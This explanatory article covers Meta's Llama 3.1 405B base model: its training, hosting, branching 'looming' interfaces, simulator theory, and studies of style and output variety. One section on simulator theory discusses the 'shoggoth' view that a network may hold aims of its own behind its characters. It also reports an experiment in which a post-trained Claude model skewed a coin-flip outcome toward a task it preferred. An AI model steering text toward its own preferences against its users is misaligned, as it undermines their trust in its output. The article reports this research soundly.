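# Llama 3.1 405B Base: Meta's 2024 base model and its use in simulator experiments

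## How Meta made the model and what a base model does

Llama 3.1 405B Base is a large language model that Meta released on July 23, 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Meta published all of them for download. On the same day, Meta also released Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, which answers questions and follows instructions, as ChatGPT does. The base model predicts text and comes from an earlier point in the same process, before Meta trained the model to act as an assistant. Fewer people used the base model than the instruct version. Some of them reached it through the hosting company Hyperbolic, explored branching continuations of its text, and thought of language models as simulators of many characters.

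### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, reports that the model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and that one token covers 3.94 characters on average in a sample of English. For any stretch of text, the network computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. In training it does this on real documents, and after each batch an optimizer adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually followed. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true next token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. It does not measure truth or helpfulness, so the network can reduce it by predicting false sentences that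 people often write.

A program produces text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens, with lower temperatures favoring them more. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p raised to the power 1/T. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, while a temperature of 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token.

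If someone types "What should I plant in a shady garden?", an instruct model would recommend hostas and ferns and might ask about the soil. A base model would continue a document where that line might appear. If the line is the title of a gardening forum thread, the next line could be "We have a north-facing strip behind the garage and everything I put there dies by July." If it is a magazine headline, a byline might follow. A second sample from the same prompt may be completely different.

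A user who wants an answer from a base model therefore writes the beginning of a document in which an answer comes next, such as an advice column with two questions already answered. Developers built early assistants this way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites a 2021 prompt containing fourteen conversations in which an assistant character behaved helpfully, so that the model would continue the pattern.

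Post-training, which the base model did not go through, makes such staging unnecessary. Meta did six rounds of it, each time first training the network on example dialogues, many written by earlier versions of the model, and then applying direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less so. The network also learned a chat format, with special tokens that mark the source of a message and the end of a turn. Meta added its safety training at this stage too.

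The Llama Team's test scores give an idea of how much post-training changed:

| Test | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 85.2 | 87.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.0 | 96.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 53.8 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 61.0 | 89.0 |

Meta ran the two sets of tests separately, so small differences in score mean little. The large differences are in mathematics and programming, where the model has to carry out a task. Before post-training began, the model had almost all of the kind of knowledge that MMLU tests.

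### Architecture, data and compute

The network is a dense Transformer. Nearly all large language models are Transformers, and "dense" means that the model uses all of its layers' weights to process every token. A mixture of experts uses only some of its weights for each token. The Llama Team chose a dense model instead because it expected training to be more stable.

Text passes through the model's 126 layers. Between layers, each token is represented as a list of 16,384 numbers (the model's width). Each layer has an attention part, in which 128 heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which expands the list to 53,248 numbers and shrinks it again. The attention heads share 8 key-value heads, so earlier text takes up a sixteenth of the memory it would need if each attention head had its own key-value head.

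These figures are enough to calculate the model's size. Each layer has about 0.57 billion weights in its attention matrices and about 2.62 billion in its three feed-forward matrices, which each measure 16,384 by 53,248. That makes 3.19 billion weights a layer and 401.6 billion for all 126 layers. The tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back add roughly 4.2 billion.

Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. Roughly 50% of the final mix was general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. The software developer Simon Willison called this description "somewhat opaque" on the day of release, and it is, because "general knowledge" could cover encyclopedia articles or message board arguments.

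When Meta filtered its web data, it dropped sites with adult content or large amounts of personal information. It deleted lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. This removed menus and cookie warnings, but Meta acknowledged that it also removed some good text. Meta also stripped out the symbols of Markdown, a simple formatting language. It trained some of the classifiers that selected high-quality pages on judgments from Llama 2's chat model, so an earlier assistant influenced the base model's training data. Meta also reduced the share of subjects that are overrepresented on the web, and its example is arts and entertainment, which is probably the most interesting detail for anyone who wants to use the model for fiction.

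A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Two belong to the forward pass, which makes the prediction, and four to the backward pass, which works out how to change each weight:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This agrees with Meta's figure, which is almost fifty times the compute used to train the largest Llama 2 model. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, also estimates training compute from parameter count and dataset size when developers disclose them.

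Meta chose the model's size to fit a set compute budget. The Llama Team trained many small models, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters, and found the size that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. Extending the trend to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Small departures from the optimum barely change the loss, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters.

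The main training run used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, the whole computation would take 67 days without interruption. In one 54-day period, the job stopped 466 times. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, mostly because of hardware problems, but the team still kept the machines doing useful work more than 90% of the time.

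### Three stages of pretraining

Everything up to the finished base model counts as pretraining, and Meta divided it into three stages.

Initial pretraining used most of the training tokens. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, rose over the first 8,000 steps to a peak of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and then fell slowly along a cosine curve. At first, each step used 4 million tokens in sequences of 4,096. Meta doubled both figures after 252 million tokens, and doubled the tokens per step again, to 16 million, after 2.87 trillion. Starting with small batches kept training stable, and enlarging them later made it more efficient. Meta also changed the data mix during training. It raised the shares of non-English and mathematical text, added newer web pages toward the end, and cut back sources found to be poor.

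Meta next trained the model to handle longer texts. Until then, it had processed at most 8,192 tokens at a time, because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Over about 800 billion tokens of long-context training, Meta lengthened the context window in six steps to 128,000 tokens, enough for a long novel. Before each new step, the model had to regain its earlier scores on short texts and find a sentence planted anywhere in a text of the current length.

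The last stage was annealing, in which the learning rate falls linearly to zero while selected data get more weight. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives its length as the final 40 million tokens, which seems likely to be a misprint. At 16 million tokens per step, that is only two and a half steps, hardly enough for averaging checkpoints, and the team annealed over 40 billion tokens in its side experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model. Meta's account gives no other figure for the length.

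Annealing was the last stage of the base model's training, so its data matter to any argument about how "raw" the model is. The mix gave extra weight to "data sources of very high quality" in selected domains, and the team had found that small amounts of good code and mathematics during annealing raise benchmark scores. Meta left out the training sets of commonly used benchmarks to keep the tests fair. In a separate trial, the team did anneal on the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 24.0% and 6.4% on the matching validation questions, while the 405-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing. Meta published no list of the annealing sources, and its description of pretraining neither mentions nor rules out dialogues or instructions written for assistants. This leaves open whether annealing made the model behave more like an assistant.

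During annealing, the team saved several copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and averaged them number by number. Averaging smooths out the random drift of the last training steps. The averaged weights are the base model that people download.

### Simulator theory

In the September 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that models like GPT, which have learned only to continue text, are not agents, genies or oracles. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls that earlier writers on AI safety sorted future AIs into these three classes. Agents pursue a goal unprompted, genies carry out an order and wait for the next, and oracles answer questions.

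In Janus's theory, a base model is a rule for continuing text, most like the laws of physics. Those laws determine how any starting state develops, whether it contains a rock or a person, and they don't favor any outcome for either. The prompt is the model's starting state. Each sampled token changes the state, and the rule is applied again. Janus calls the model the simulator, and the characters and processes that appear in the text simulacra. A simulacrum can pursue goals cleverly for pages, but the same weights can also generate its enemy's speech, without favoring either character, and they stop generating both when the scene ends.

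The way pretraining works gives some reason to believe this. Pretraining scores the network on how well it predicts each token in existing documents. The network is never scored on the consequences of a long passage it has written. So pretraining, unlike training for reward, puts no direct pressure on the network to steer a text toward an outcome.

The theory also explains why a prompt to a base model works as evidence about what kind of document this is, rather than as an order. Documents that contain the sentence "Write a brilliant poem about the sea" are mostly class assignments and requests to strangers. A title, a poet's name and a first line suggest a document more likely to contain a good poem. Single failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. If the prompt reads like a weak student's homework, a wrong answer may be the best prediction. Marks and colleagues compare this to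 a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the correct temperature.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic restated the theory in February 2026 and extended it to assistants. In their version, pretraining produces a network that can simulate many personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic describes the Assistant before post-training as "pure roleplay". Marks and colleagues do not claim these ideas are original, and they cite Janus among their predecessors.

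Some critics dislike the word "simulator" because predicting people is a different and harder task than being a person. A network that predicts a chemist, a poet and a liar needs abilities that none of the three has, and it need not work internally as any of them does. A defender can accept all this, since the theory already separates the rule for making predictions from the characters, and "simulator" describes what happens when someone feeds the predictions back in as new text. But the theory then helps a reader interpret the output while revealing rather little about the computation behind it.

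The more serious objection is that the network might have aims of its own. The shoggoth, a tentacled monster that holds up a friendly mask, represents this idea. On this view, the characters are masks, and the network could one day stop playing them. Marks and colleagues contrast this with what they call the operating system view, in which the network runs the characters as a computer runs programs, and only the characters have goals.

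They have evidence on both. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, it treated them as part of a programming notebook and continued with the notebook's metadata. This is how a base model behaves, and it is hard to see an alien purpose in it. The result of a second experiment was less clear. In the text, a user promises a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer if a coin lands heads and one that it tends to avoid if the coin lands tails, then starts to announce the result. The model continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time, although the user was speaking, not the Assistant. The preference persisted across fifty variants. The base model that Anthropic used to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about 50%.

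For base models, the coin experiment favors Janus's view. The bias appeared only after post-training, and even there Marks and colleagues can explain it as the Assistant's traits leaking into the rest of the text. They do not think their observations settle the matter. The experiments used Claude models, so applying the results to Llama 3.1 405B Base assumes that base models made by similar methods are alike in this respect. That seems reasonable, but nobody has shown it by running the coin test on Llama.

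### Near the frontier in 2024, far behind in 2026

When Meta released the model, it was close to the best publicly available. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* profile gives it 128 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than forty benchmarks into one score. It ranked second among the 67 models Epoch tracked at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released two months earlier, also has 128, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130.

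By December 2026, the same score of 128 points ranked it 169th of 248 models, tied with three others, and the top score was 173. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it answers 51% correctly and the best model answers 97%. On the hardest problems in MATH, it answers 50% correctly and the best model answers 98%.

Epoch AI describes the version it scored as instruction-tuned, so these results are for the instruct model. Meta's own 2024 comparison is the best guide to the base model, but it covers few rivals because most developers had not released their base models or the data needed to test them. On MMLU, the base model scored 85.2, compared with 86.4 for GPT-4, 83.7 for Google's Gemini Ultra, and 81.1 for Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B, the closest model in size with published weights.

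## How people reached the model and explored its text in branches

Anyone who accepted Meta's license could download Llama 3.1 405B Base from the day of its release, but very few people owned a computer that could run it. Most users sent their text to a hosting company and paid for each token.

### Memory requirements

Because the model is dense, a program that runs it quickly has to keep all the weights in fast memory. Meta published the weights in BF16, a number format that takes two bytes per weight:

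405 × 10⁹ weights × 2 bytes = 810 GB

Meta trained the model on Nvidia's H100, a chip with 80 GB of memory. A typical server has eight of them, or 640 GB, which is too little to hold the model in BF16. In FP8, a format that takes one byte per weight, the model needs 405 GB and leaves 235 GB free. Converting to FP8 rounds each weight much more coarsely, because BF16 can represent 128 values between one power of two and the next, while the usual FP8 format for weights can represent only 8.

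The text itself also takes up memory. For every token so far, the program stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that the attention heads can use them again without recomputing them. Each list has 128 numbers per key-value head, and the model has 8 such heads in each of its 126 layers:

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.52 MB per token

A text of 32,768 tokens therefore needs about 17 GB, and one that fills the whole context window needs about 66 GB. Without the shared key-value heads, the shorter text would need about 270 GB and would not fit beside the FP8 weights on a server with eight H100s.

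The hardware guide ApX recommends eight Nvidia H200s (141 GB each) for one person using the 16-bit weights with a fairly short text. An independent researcher who experimented on the instruct model in 2026 used FP8 on eight H100s, because that was the only way to fit the model on rented hardware at an acceptable price. The base model is the same size, so the same limits apply.

Home users had a harder time. Mozilla packaged the base model, in *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* (2024), to run on Windows, macOS, Linux and three other operating systems. This made installation easier, but the weights still take up about 203 GB, even at half a byte each. A desktop computer that reads 100 GB from memory per second would need about two seconds to read them all, which it has to do for every new token. A continuation of 100 tokens would take more than three minutes, and generating five to choose from, one after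 another, would take about 17 minutes.

### Hosted access, 2024 to 2026

Meta's license, dated July 23, 2024, let other companies offer the model. It is royalty-free, permits copying, modification and redistribution, and has no end date, though Meta can terminate it if the user breaks its terms. Companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Its use policy forbids impersonating people without their consent and presenting the model's output as human writing. Both rules could matter to people who simulate real authors. Users must also agree to share their contact details before downloading the weights from Hugging Face.

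OpenRouter, which passes requests on to hosting companies, added the base model on August 2, 2024, ten days after its release. OpenRouter's early listing gives a price of $2 per million tokens for both the prompt and the generated text, and a limit of 32,768 tokens, about a quarter of the model's maximum.

The host most closely associated with the model was Hyperbolic, a company that rents out computing power and ran open models for paying users. Hyperbolic announced a BF16 version "a few weeks" after its first one, which was presumably in FP8. The new version used the weights as Meta had published them, without rounding. Hyperbolic also advertised BF16 as faster. It is faster than 32-bit numbers but not faster than FP8, because a server has to read twice as many bytes for each token in BF16 as in FP8. Hyperbolic called base models "far more creative and capable" than instruct models but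 gave no measurements. Meta's own tests contradict the claim about capability, at least for mathematics and programming.

Hyperbolic then brought the model to Poe, Quora's chat platform with millions of monthly users. In its Poe announcement, Hyperbolic said the base model had "gained popularity within the AI community". Programmers could also reach it through LLM, Simon Willison's tool for running prompts in a terminal, by using the plugin *llm-hyperbolic*, which added the model as "hyper-base". The plugin's instructions include questions as sample prompts for the chat models and an unfinished phrase about "merging with the cosmic overmind" for the base model.

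The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy brought the model to a wider audience with his video lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*. According to notes on the lecture, he demonstrated the Llama 3.1 base model on Hyperbolic and described it as a simulator of internet documents, one token at a time.

Prices ranged from $2 to $4 per million tokens. ApX and ModelsLab, a reseller that added the model on February 20, 2026, both list $4.

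OpenRouter reports that no provider has served the model there since April 16, 2026. Hyperbolic has closed its old service, according to its documentation from October 2026. Requests to the old address now return an error message, and the company's new service accepts only chat requests and offers no base completion models. Hyperbolic suggests that customers who want to serve a model themselves rent GPUs.

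ModelsLab's listing is a doubtful substitute. Its sample code sends a chat message, and it lists function calling and system prompts, which are assistant features. It shows no way to send plain text for the model to continue, which is necessary for the technique that made the model popular with its most dedicated users.

### Looming

Looming means sampling several continuations of a text, choosing or editing one, and branching again from any point. It begins with a raw completion request, which might look like this:

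```
{
  "model": "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-405B",
  "prompt": "Diary of a lighthouse keeper\n\nJanuary 3.",
  "max_tokens": 100,
  "temperature": 0.9,
  "n": 5
}
```

The server feeds the prompt to the model exactly as written and returns up to 100 new tokens. The last line sets the number of separate samples to five. A chat request would instead contain a list of messages, which the server would put into the chat format that only the instruct model had learned.

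Suppose the five samples continue the diary with a storm, a shipwreck, a list of supplies, a visit from an inspector, and a second copy of the title. The writer picks the list of supplies, deletes its last line, types "Eleven candles, though I counted twelve last night", and requests five more samples. A few rounds later, the story has become a dull murder mystery. The writer can go back to the list of supplies and take a different branch, or return to the beginning and continue from the inspector's visit.

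The result is a tree in which each node holds a piece of text. The prompt for a new request is all the text on the path from the root to the current node. Text in other branches isn't in the prompt and doesn't affect the new samples, so an inspector's visit in one branch can contradict a murder in another without causing problems.

*The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a guide to these methods, suggests temperatures from 0.5 to just above 1. Lower temperatures may produce repetition, and users mostly got gibberish above 1.5. The guide recommends five to ten samples per round near the start of a tree, where variety is most useful, and fewer than three a few levels down. Longer samples take more time to read but can develop a story in more interesting ways. The guide predates Llama 3.1 and draws mainly on experience with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, so its numbers are only a starting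 point for Meta's model.

A person can steer the text a long way by choosing among samples, without typing anything. Someone who picks one of five samples twenty times has selected one of 5²⁰ possible paths, or about 95 trillion. Each choice becomes part of the next prompt. A reader who keeps choosing the funniest sample soon has a prompt that looks like the work of a comic writer, and the model continues in that style. *The Compleat Cybornaut* gives Janus's name for this, "manual iterative rejection sampling". Because of this selection, a loomed text is poor evidence of what the model usually writes, unless its maker also publishes the rejected branches.

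The method suits fiction better than scientific papers. Generated text tends to drift from the style and content of the prompt, and it drifts further as more of the model's own text enters the context. A strange turn in fiction can pass for the author's choice, but one false claim in a scientific paper makes the document look like a bad paper, so the model is likely to continue it as one. The guide suggests using a base model to produce many ideas and a post-trained model to pursue the best ones.

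### Loom and its successors

The idea of branching text predates both Llama 3.1 and Janus's essay on simulators. In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) described models such as GPT-3 as "multiverse generators" and tested a writing interface built on that idea. They compared the texts a model could produce to the branches of the universe in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every possible outcome happens in some branch. Each sample follows one branch of the possible text. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, an introduction to Janus's writings, says this idea and simulator theory are probably Janus's two most important concepts.

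Janus made Loom, the program that gave looming its name. *The Compleat Cybornaut* reports that Janus first built it for Latitude, the company behind the text game AI Dungeon. The public version is on GitHub under the account name socketteer, with instructions that describe it as an experimental interface for GPT-3, "unstable and poorly documented". Loom shows the text either as a continuous story or as a tree that the user can rearrange. One command generates any number of children for the current node, and others move to its parent or siblings. Users can edit a node in place or keep the original and save the edit as a new sibling. They can also replace a single token with one of the model's alternatives, which allows much finer branching than choosing between paragraphs. Loom saves the whole tree as a file, including abandoned branches, so a researcher can later check how much selection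 went into a text.

Many people found it easier to use Loom inside Obsidian, a note-taking application. A programmer called celeste released a plugin for this, known as loomsidian, on May 3, 2023. According to tel-0s's copy of *loom(sidian)*, pressing Ctrl and the space bar generates a set of continuations from the cursor's position. The tree appears in a sidebar, and Alt with the arrow keys moves between branches. Another shortcut splits a node at the cursor, so a user who likes only the first half of a sample can branch from there.

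The plugin has been downloaded 6,302 times, according to its download page. Daily downloads peaked at 63 on September 4, 2024, about a month after OpenRouter listed the base model. The timing is consistent with a rise in interest in base models, but the plugin also works with other models, and one busy day could have many causes.

### What a session cost

Looming uses far more tokens than the finished text contains. Every request sends the whole prompt again, and a host that charges for prompt tokens charges for all of them each time.

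Take a session that starts with a prompt of 2,000 tokens. In each round, the user requests five continuations of 100 tokens, in separate requests, and adds one of them to the text. The first round sends 5 × 2,000 = 10,000 prompt tokens. The second sends 5 × 2,100, and the twentieth sends 5 × 3,900. Over 20 rounds:

- Prompt tokens: 5 × (2,000 + 2,100 + … + 3,900) = 295,000
- New tokens: 5 × 100 × 20 = 10,000
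- Total: 305,000 tokens, or $0.61 at $2 per million

The user gets 2,000 new tokens, about three pages. Almost 97% of the bill is for processing text the user already had.

This cost falls to 69,000 tokens, or about $0.14, if the host generates all five samples in one request and charges for the prompt once. However, *Getting Started with Base Models*, an introductory web page, warns that one popular program for running models at home returns only one sample per request. Longer samples also reduce the cost. Four rounds of 500 tokens add the same amount of text for 65,000 tokens, but the user makes four choices instead of twenty and has less control over the result.

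The cost of a session grows faster than its length because the prompt keeps getting longer. With the same settings, 100 rounds would use about 3.5 million tokens and cost $7.05, more than eleven times as much as 20 rounds.

These were still small sums, and renting a server costs much more. In a Hacker News discussion around December 2025, the user reilly3000 put the rent for one Nvidia B200, a chip with 192 GB of memory, at just under $5 an hour. Four of them, at almost $20 an hour, can hold the FP8 weights with memory to spare. One hour's rent would have paid for more than thirty of the 20-round sessions at OpenRouter's old price. A hosting company can spread the cost of a server over many customers, but one person who stops to read five samples and think about them leaves it idle most of the time.

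### Adoption by the cyborgism community

Cyborgism is a research approach in which people use language models to extend their own thinking but still set the goals and do the planning themselves. Looming suits this approach because the person chooses among continuations that the model generates. *The Compleat Cybornaut* reports that people in this community often strongly prefer base models to post-trained ones for their breadth, creativity and flexibility, although base models are harder to control.

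The best evidence that this community adopted Llama 3.1 405B Base is a 2024 funding proposal by a developer called ampdot on Manifund, a site for charitable grants. The project, *Act I*, put people and AI characters into shared chat channels, where any of them could start or leave a conversation. In a comment on the proposal, ampdot wrote that some characters ran on Claude, Gemini or post-trained versions of Llama, and that all the others ran on the 405B base model in BF16. The characters included François Arago, a 19th-century French scientist, and several from online fiction.

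In the proposal, ampdot claimed to be "the #1 user of LLaMa 405B Base via Hyperbolic/OpenRouter" and still often ran into limits on the number of requests. The budget included $1,500 a month for hundreds of millions of tokens across several models and an optional $60,000 for hardware to run the base model independently. Only three or four people took part on a typical day. If ampdot's claim is right, the model's heaviest user was a small group, and total demand was probably modest.

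Janus was the most active human member of *Act I*, according to ampdot, and for several weeks used it as the main way of interacting with language models. Janus therefore had regular contact with characters that ran on the model, but this is not evidence that Janus chose the model or of what Janus thought of it. *Act I* has a stronger connection to cyborgism, because ampdot had worked with researchers in a 2023 training program on the subject, and one of the project's supporters called it one of the most important in the "Cyborgism alignment agenda".

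People outside this circle were interested too. Hyperbolic's BF16 announcement names Karpathy, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside, and two others who had tried base models or written about them. Because the announcement was an advertisement, it is better evidence of who was curious than of how many people kept using the model.

Much of the model's appeal came from its availability. *Getting Started with Base Models* sends readers to Hyperbolic's 405B model first and recommends loomsidian for exploring it. But it leaves the Llama models off its list of "known good" base models and classes them as annealed, which it says makes a base model less useful to work with directly. The list has four models. OpenAI had withdrawn code-davinci-002 and offered the GPT-4 base model only to selected researchers. The other two, GPT-2 and Gemma 2, were much smaller, and the page labels Gemma 2 "cursed".

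More than a year later, another user in the Hacker News discussion, cubefox, could still find only one company hosting a large base model, Hyperbolic. Cubefox expected DeepSeek's newest base model to be better but could find no one who served it, and concluded that the 2024 Llama might be the best available.

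## What users and researchers observed

Most reports about Llama 3.1 405B Base are based on one to three samples of a single prompt, which can show that the model can do something but not how often it does it. One team of linguists tested the model on a collection of texts, and other researchers measured smaller, closely related Llama models.

### Continuing web pages

Andrej Karpathy gave the best-documented demonstrations in his February 2025 lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, which shows the prompts and the outputs. He limited each continuation to about 128 tokens.

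Karpathy entered "What is 2+2?" three times and got three continuations, each a plausible web page. Only the first answered the question, giving 4 before turning into an essay on objective truth. The second left open whether the answer was 4 or 22 and went on to discuss mathematics as a human activity. In the third, the question became the title of a blog post with no comments.

Karpathy then pasted in the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on zebras, and the model reproduced a long stretch of the article with only a word changed here and there. He explained that developers often repeat high-quality documents during training, so the model might have been trained on the page ten times. He was describing common practice and did not have Meta's figures. An impressive passage from a base model may therefore be someone else's writing, so its source is worth checking.

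Karpathy prompted the model with the opening of Wikipedia's article on the 2024 US presidential election, which the model could not have memorized because the election took place after its knowledge cutoff. In one sample, Donald Trump and Mike Pence beat Hillary Clinton and Tim Kaine. In another, Trump and Ron DeSantis beat Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. The second sample described Biden as the first president to lose reelection since George H. W. Bush, two sentences after mentioning Trump's defeat in 2020. Both samples sounded as confident as the zebra article, so a reader could not tell from the tone which text was invented.

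The model could also do useful work if the prompt set up a pattern. Given ten English words with their Korean translations, it correctly translated an eleventh, "teacher". Karpathy got it to act as an assistant by prompting it with a conversation, written by ChatGPT, in which a helpful AI explains photosynthesis and drafts an email. He added a new question from the human, "Why is the sky blue?", and the model wrote the assistant's answer, about Rayleigh scattering. If left running, it would also have written the human's next question, because it was continuing the whole transcript.

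When Karpathy entered the same question alone, the model added more questions and then an advertisement for a museum exhibition about weather. He showed only one sample for each prompt, but the contrast is what simulator theory predicts, because it treats the assistant as a character that the prompt sets up.

### Recognizing and imitating authors

Truesight is the cyborgism community's word for a model's ability to infer who wrote a text, or facts about the author, from the text alone. Training on next-token prediction encourages this ability because identifying the author helps a model predict the next word. Users had already noticed it in the GPT-4 base model.

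The clearest anecdote about Llama comes from a discussion on LessWrong, a forum with many posts about AI. The blogger Dynomight had asked ten models who wrote a post that was not yet published. Kimi K2 and Claude 4.5 Opus named Dynomight. Five models, including GPT-5.2, guessed the better-known blogger Scott Alexander, and the other three named three different people. Another user then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the post followed by "Author:", and the model continued with "dynomiiiiiiiiiight". When the user resampled a couple of times, the model kept adding extra letters to the name but gave the blog's web address correctly.

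Dynomight suspected that the stretched name came from an old subscription form on the blog, which had spelled it that way. If the form appeared after each post, the stretched name would be a likely continuation of a Dynomight post. Meta's filter for repeated lines might not have removed it, because it checked one batch of documents at a time and a small blog's pages could have been spread over many batches.

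The odd spelling makes a lucky guess very unlikely. It also suggests that the model was recognizing a style and partly remembering what the blog's pages looked like. The post itself was too recent for the model to have memorized.

The exchange is a weak comparison between models. The other ten models had to answer a question, while Llama had to continue a document. One commenter objected that a single answer from each model is little evidence, and Dynomight replied with the results of a second run, in which the prompt ruled out Scott Alexander. Claude was right again, but Kimi K2 changed its answer to "A". Nobody in the discussion tried Llama on posts by other writers, so we can't tell from the exchange how often it would name the wrong person.

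Assistant models can also identify authors from their writing. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) describes tests by the writer Kelsey Piper on her own unpublished work. Claude named her every time, including when a friend repeated the test on another computer and when Piper ran it again through the API with no identifying context. It also recognized her from a student progress report, a movie review, fiction and a college application essay. ChatGPT sometimes succeeded. By 2026, then, truesight alone had become little reason to choose a base model.

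Imitation is a stronger reason to use the model. In the same LessWrong discussion, Dynomight said a friend had spent a long time trying to get various models to copy the blog's style and found that using Llama 3.1 405B Base was "the most critical thing". This anecdote is second-hand and comes without samples, but it fits the only systematic measurement of the model's style.

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and Cvrček took texts of many genres from a collection of contemporary British English. They gave each model the first 500 words of a text and compared its continuation with what the human author had written next. Their software counted 67 grammatical features, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, and combined them into six dimensions of style. One runs from involved, conversational to dense, informational writing, and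 another measures how narrative a text is.

For each dimension, they calculated a normalized shift:

b = average of (human score − model score) ÷ SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the first and second parts of the human texts. Dividing by it allows for the fact that human authors also change style partway through. The overall result is the length of the vector formed by the six shifts:

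B = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₆²)

A model with shifts of 3 and 4 on two dimensions and none on the others would score 5, and lower is better.

Llama 3.1 405B Base had the best overall score in English, ahead of versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. On average, its continuations differed from the human ones about as much as the two parts of the human texts differed from each other. The instruct version failed completely on some texts, and its continuations of them clustered around −30 on the first dimension, far toward the informational end, even though the originals varied.

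The team's example is a memoir passage about the word "hope". The base model continued in the same plain, reflective voice, while GPT-4.5 added many adjectives and introduced a sick husband named Derek.

This is the best evidence that the base model is unusually good at continuing a given style, but the score has weaknesses. It uses averages, so a continuation that is too formal can cancel out one that is too chatty. Part of the difference between the base and instruct models may also come from their prompts. The base model received only the text, while the instruct model also received an instruction to continue in the same style for at least five thousand words. Milička and colleagues needed the instruction because instruct models otherwise tended to summarize the text or answer questions in it. The benchmark therefore compares the two models as people would use them.

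The result also applies only to English. Neither version of Llama produced usable text in Czech, the other language in the study.

### Variety and mode collapse

Many users prefer base models because they find that assistant models give nearly the same output across many samples, a loss of variety called mode collapse.

Users often attribute repetitive output to the difference between pretraining and training for reward. Pretraining teaches a network to match the whole range of documents, including rare ones, so its samples should vary about as much as real text does. Training for reward only requires answers that score well, and the easiest way to produce them is to learn a few reliable openings or templates. Once a text begins with one, the model keeps following it, so a person asking for stories gets the same average story again and again.

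In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters for loss of variety. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. The base models gave each number roughly equally often, while Meta's instruct models answered "7" most of the time. Seven was also the base models' most common answer, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

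They also asked for ten random numbers at once. In a truly random list of ten numbers from 0 to 10, about three are repeats of earlier ones:

10 − 11 × (1 − (10/11)¹⁰) ≈ 3.2

Lists from the base models most often had three repeats, while those from the post-trained models most often had none, which looks more random to people but is less random.

West and Potts then had the models play games against a program that could see their probabilities and choose the best reply. A predictable player loses badly to such an opponent. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

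| Game | Model size | Base | Meta's instruct | Perfectly random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock paper scissors | 8B | −21.6 | −36.9 | 0 |
| Rock paper scissors | 70B | −15.0 | −50.1 | 0 |
| Hide and seek | 8B | 33.8 | −13.0 | 71.4 |
| Hide and seek | 70B | 51.0 | −38.0 | 71.4 |

In a small poetry contest, human judges rated the base models' poems the most original and the post-trained models' poems more pleasant.

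Stories are closer to what most users of the 405B model were writing. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and instruct versions of Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on stories beginning "Once upon a time". The instruct models' stories varied much less in meaning. With most ways of prompting, variety also fell as the instruct models got larger. When the prompt asked for several stories at once, variety stayed roughly constant across sizes but was still well below the base models' level. If the pattern continues to 405 billion parameters, the gap in variety between the 405B base and instruct models should be wide.

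The measurements support the users' complaint about lost variety better than they support blaming reinforcement learning for it. Meta made its instruct models by training on example dialogues and preferences, so reinforcement learning cannot be the whole cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examined Olmo 3, a model family with published checkpoints from every stage of post-training. The Think and Instruct versions went through the same three stages, ending with reinforcement learning, but learned from different data, which affected where they lost variety. The Think version lost more in the first stage, which used a narrow set of worked reasoning examples. The Instruct version lost more in the second stage, which used preferences. Both had lost variety before reinforcement learning began.

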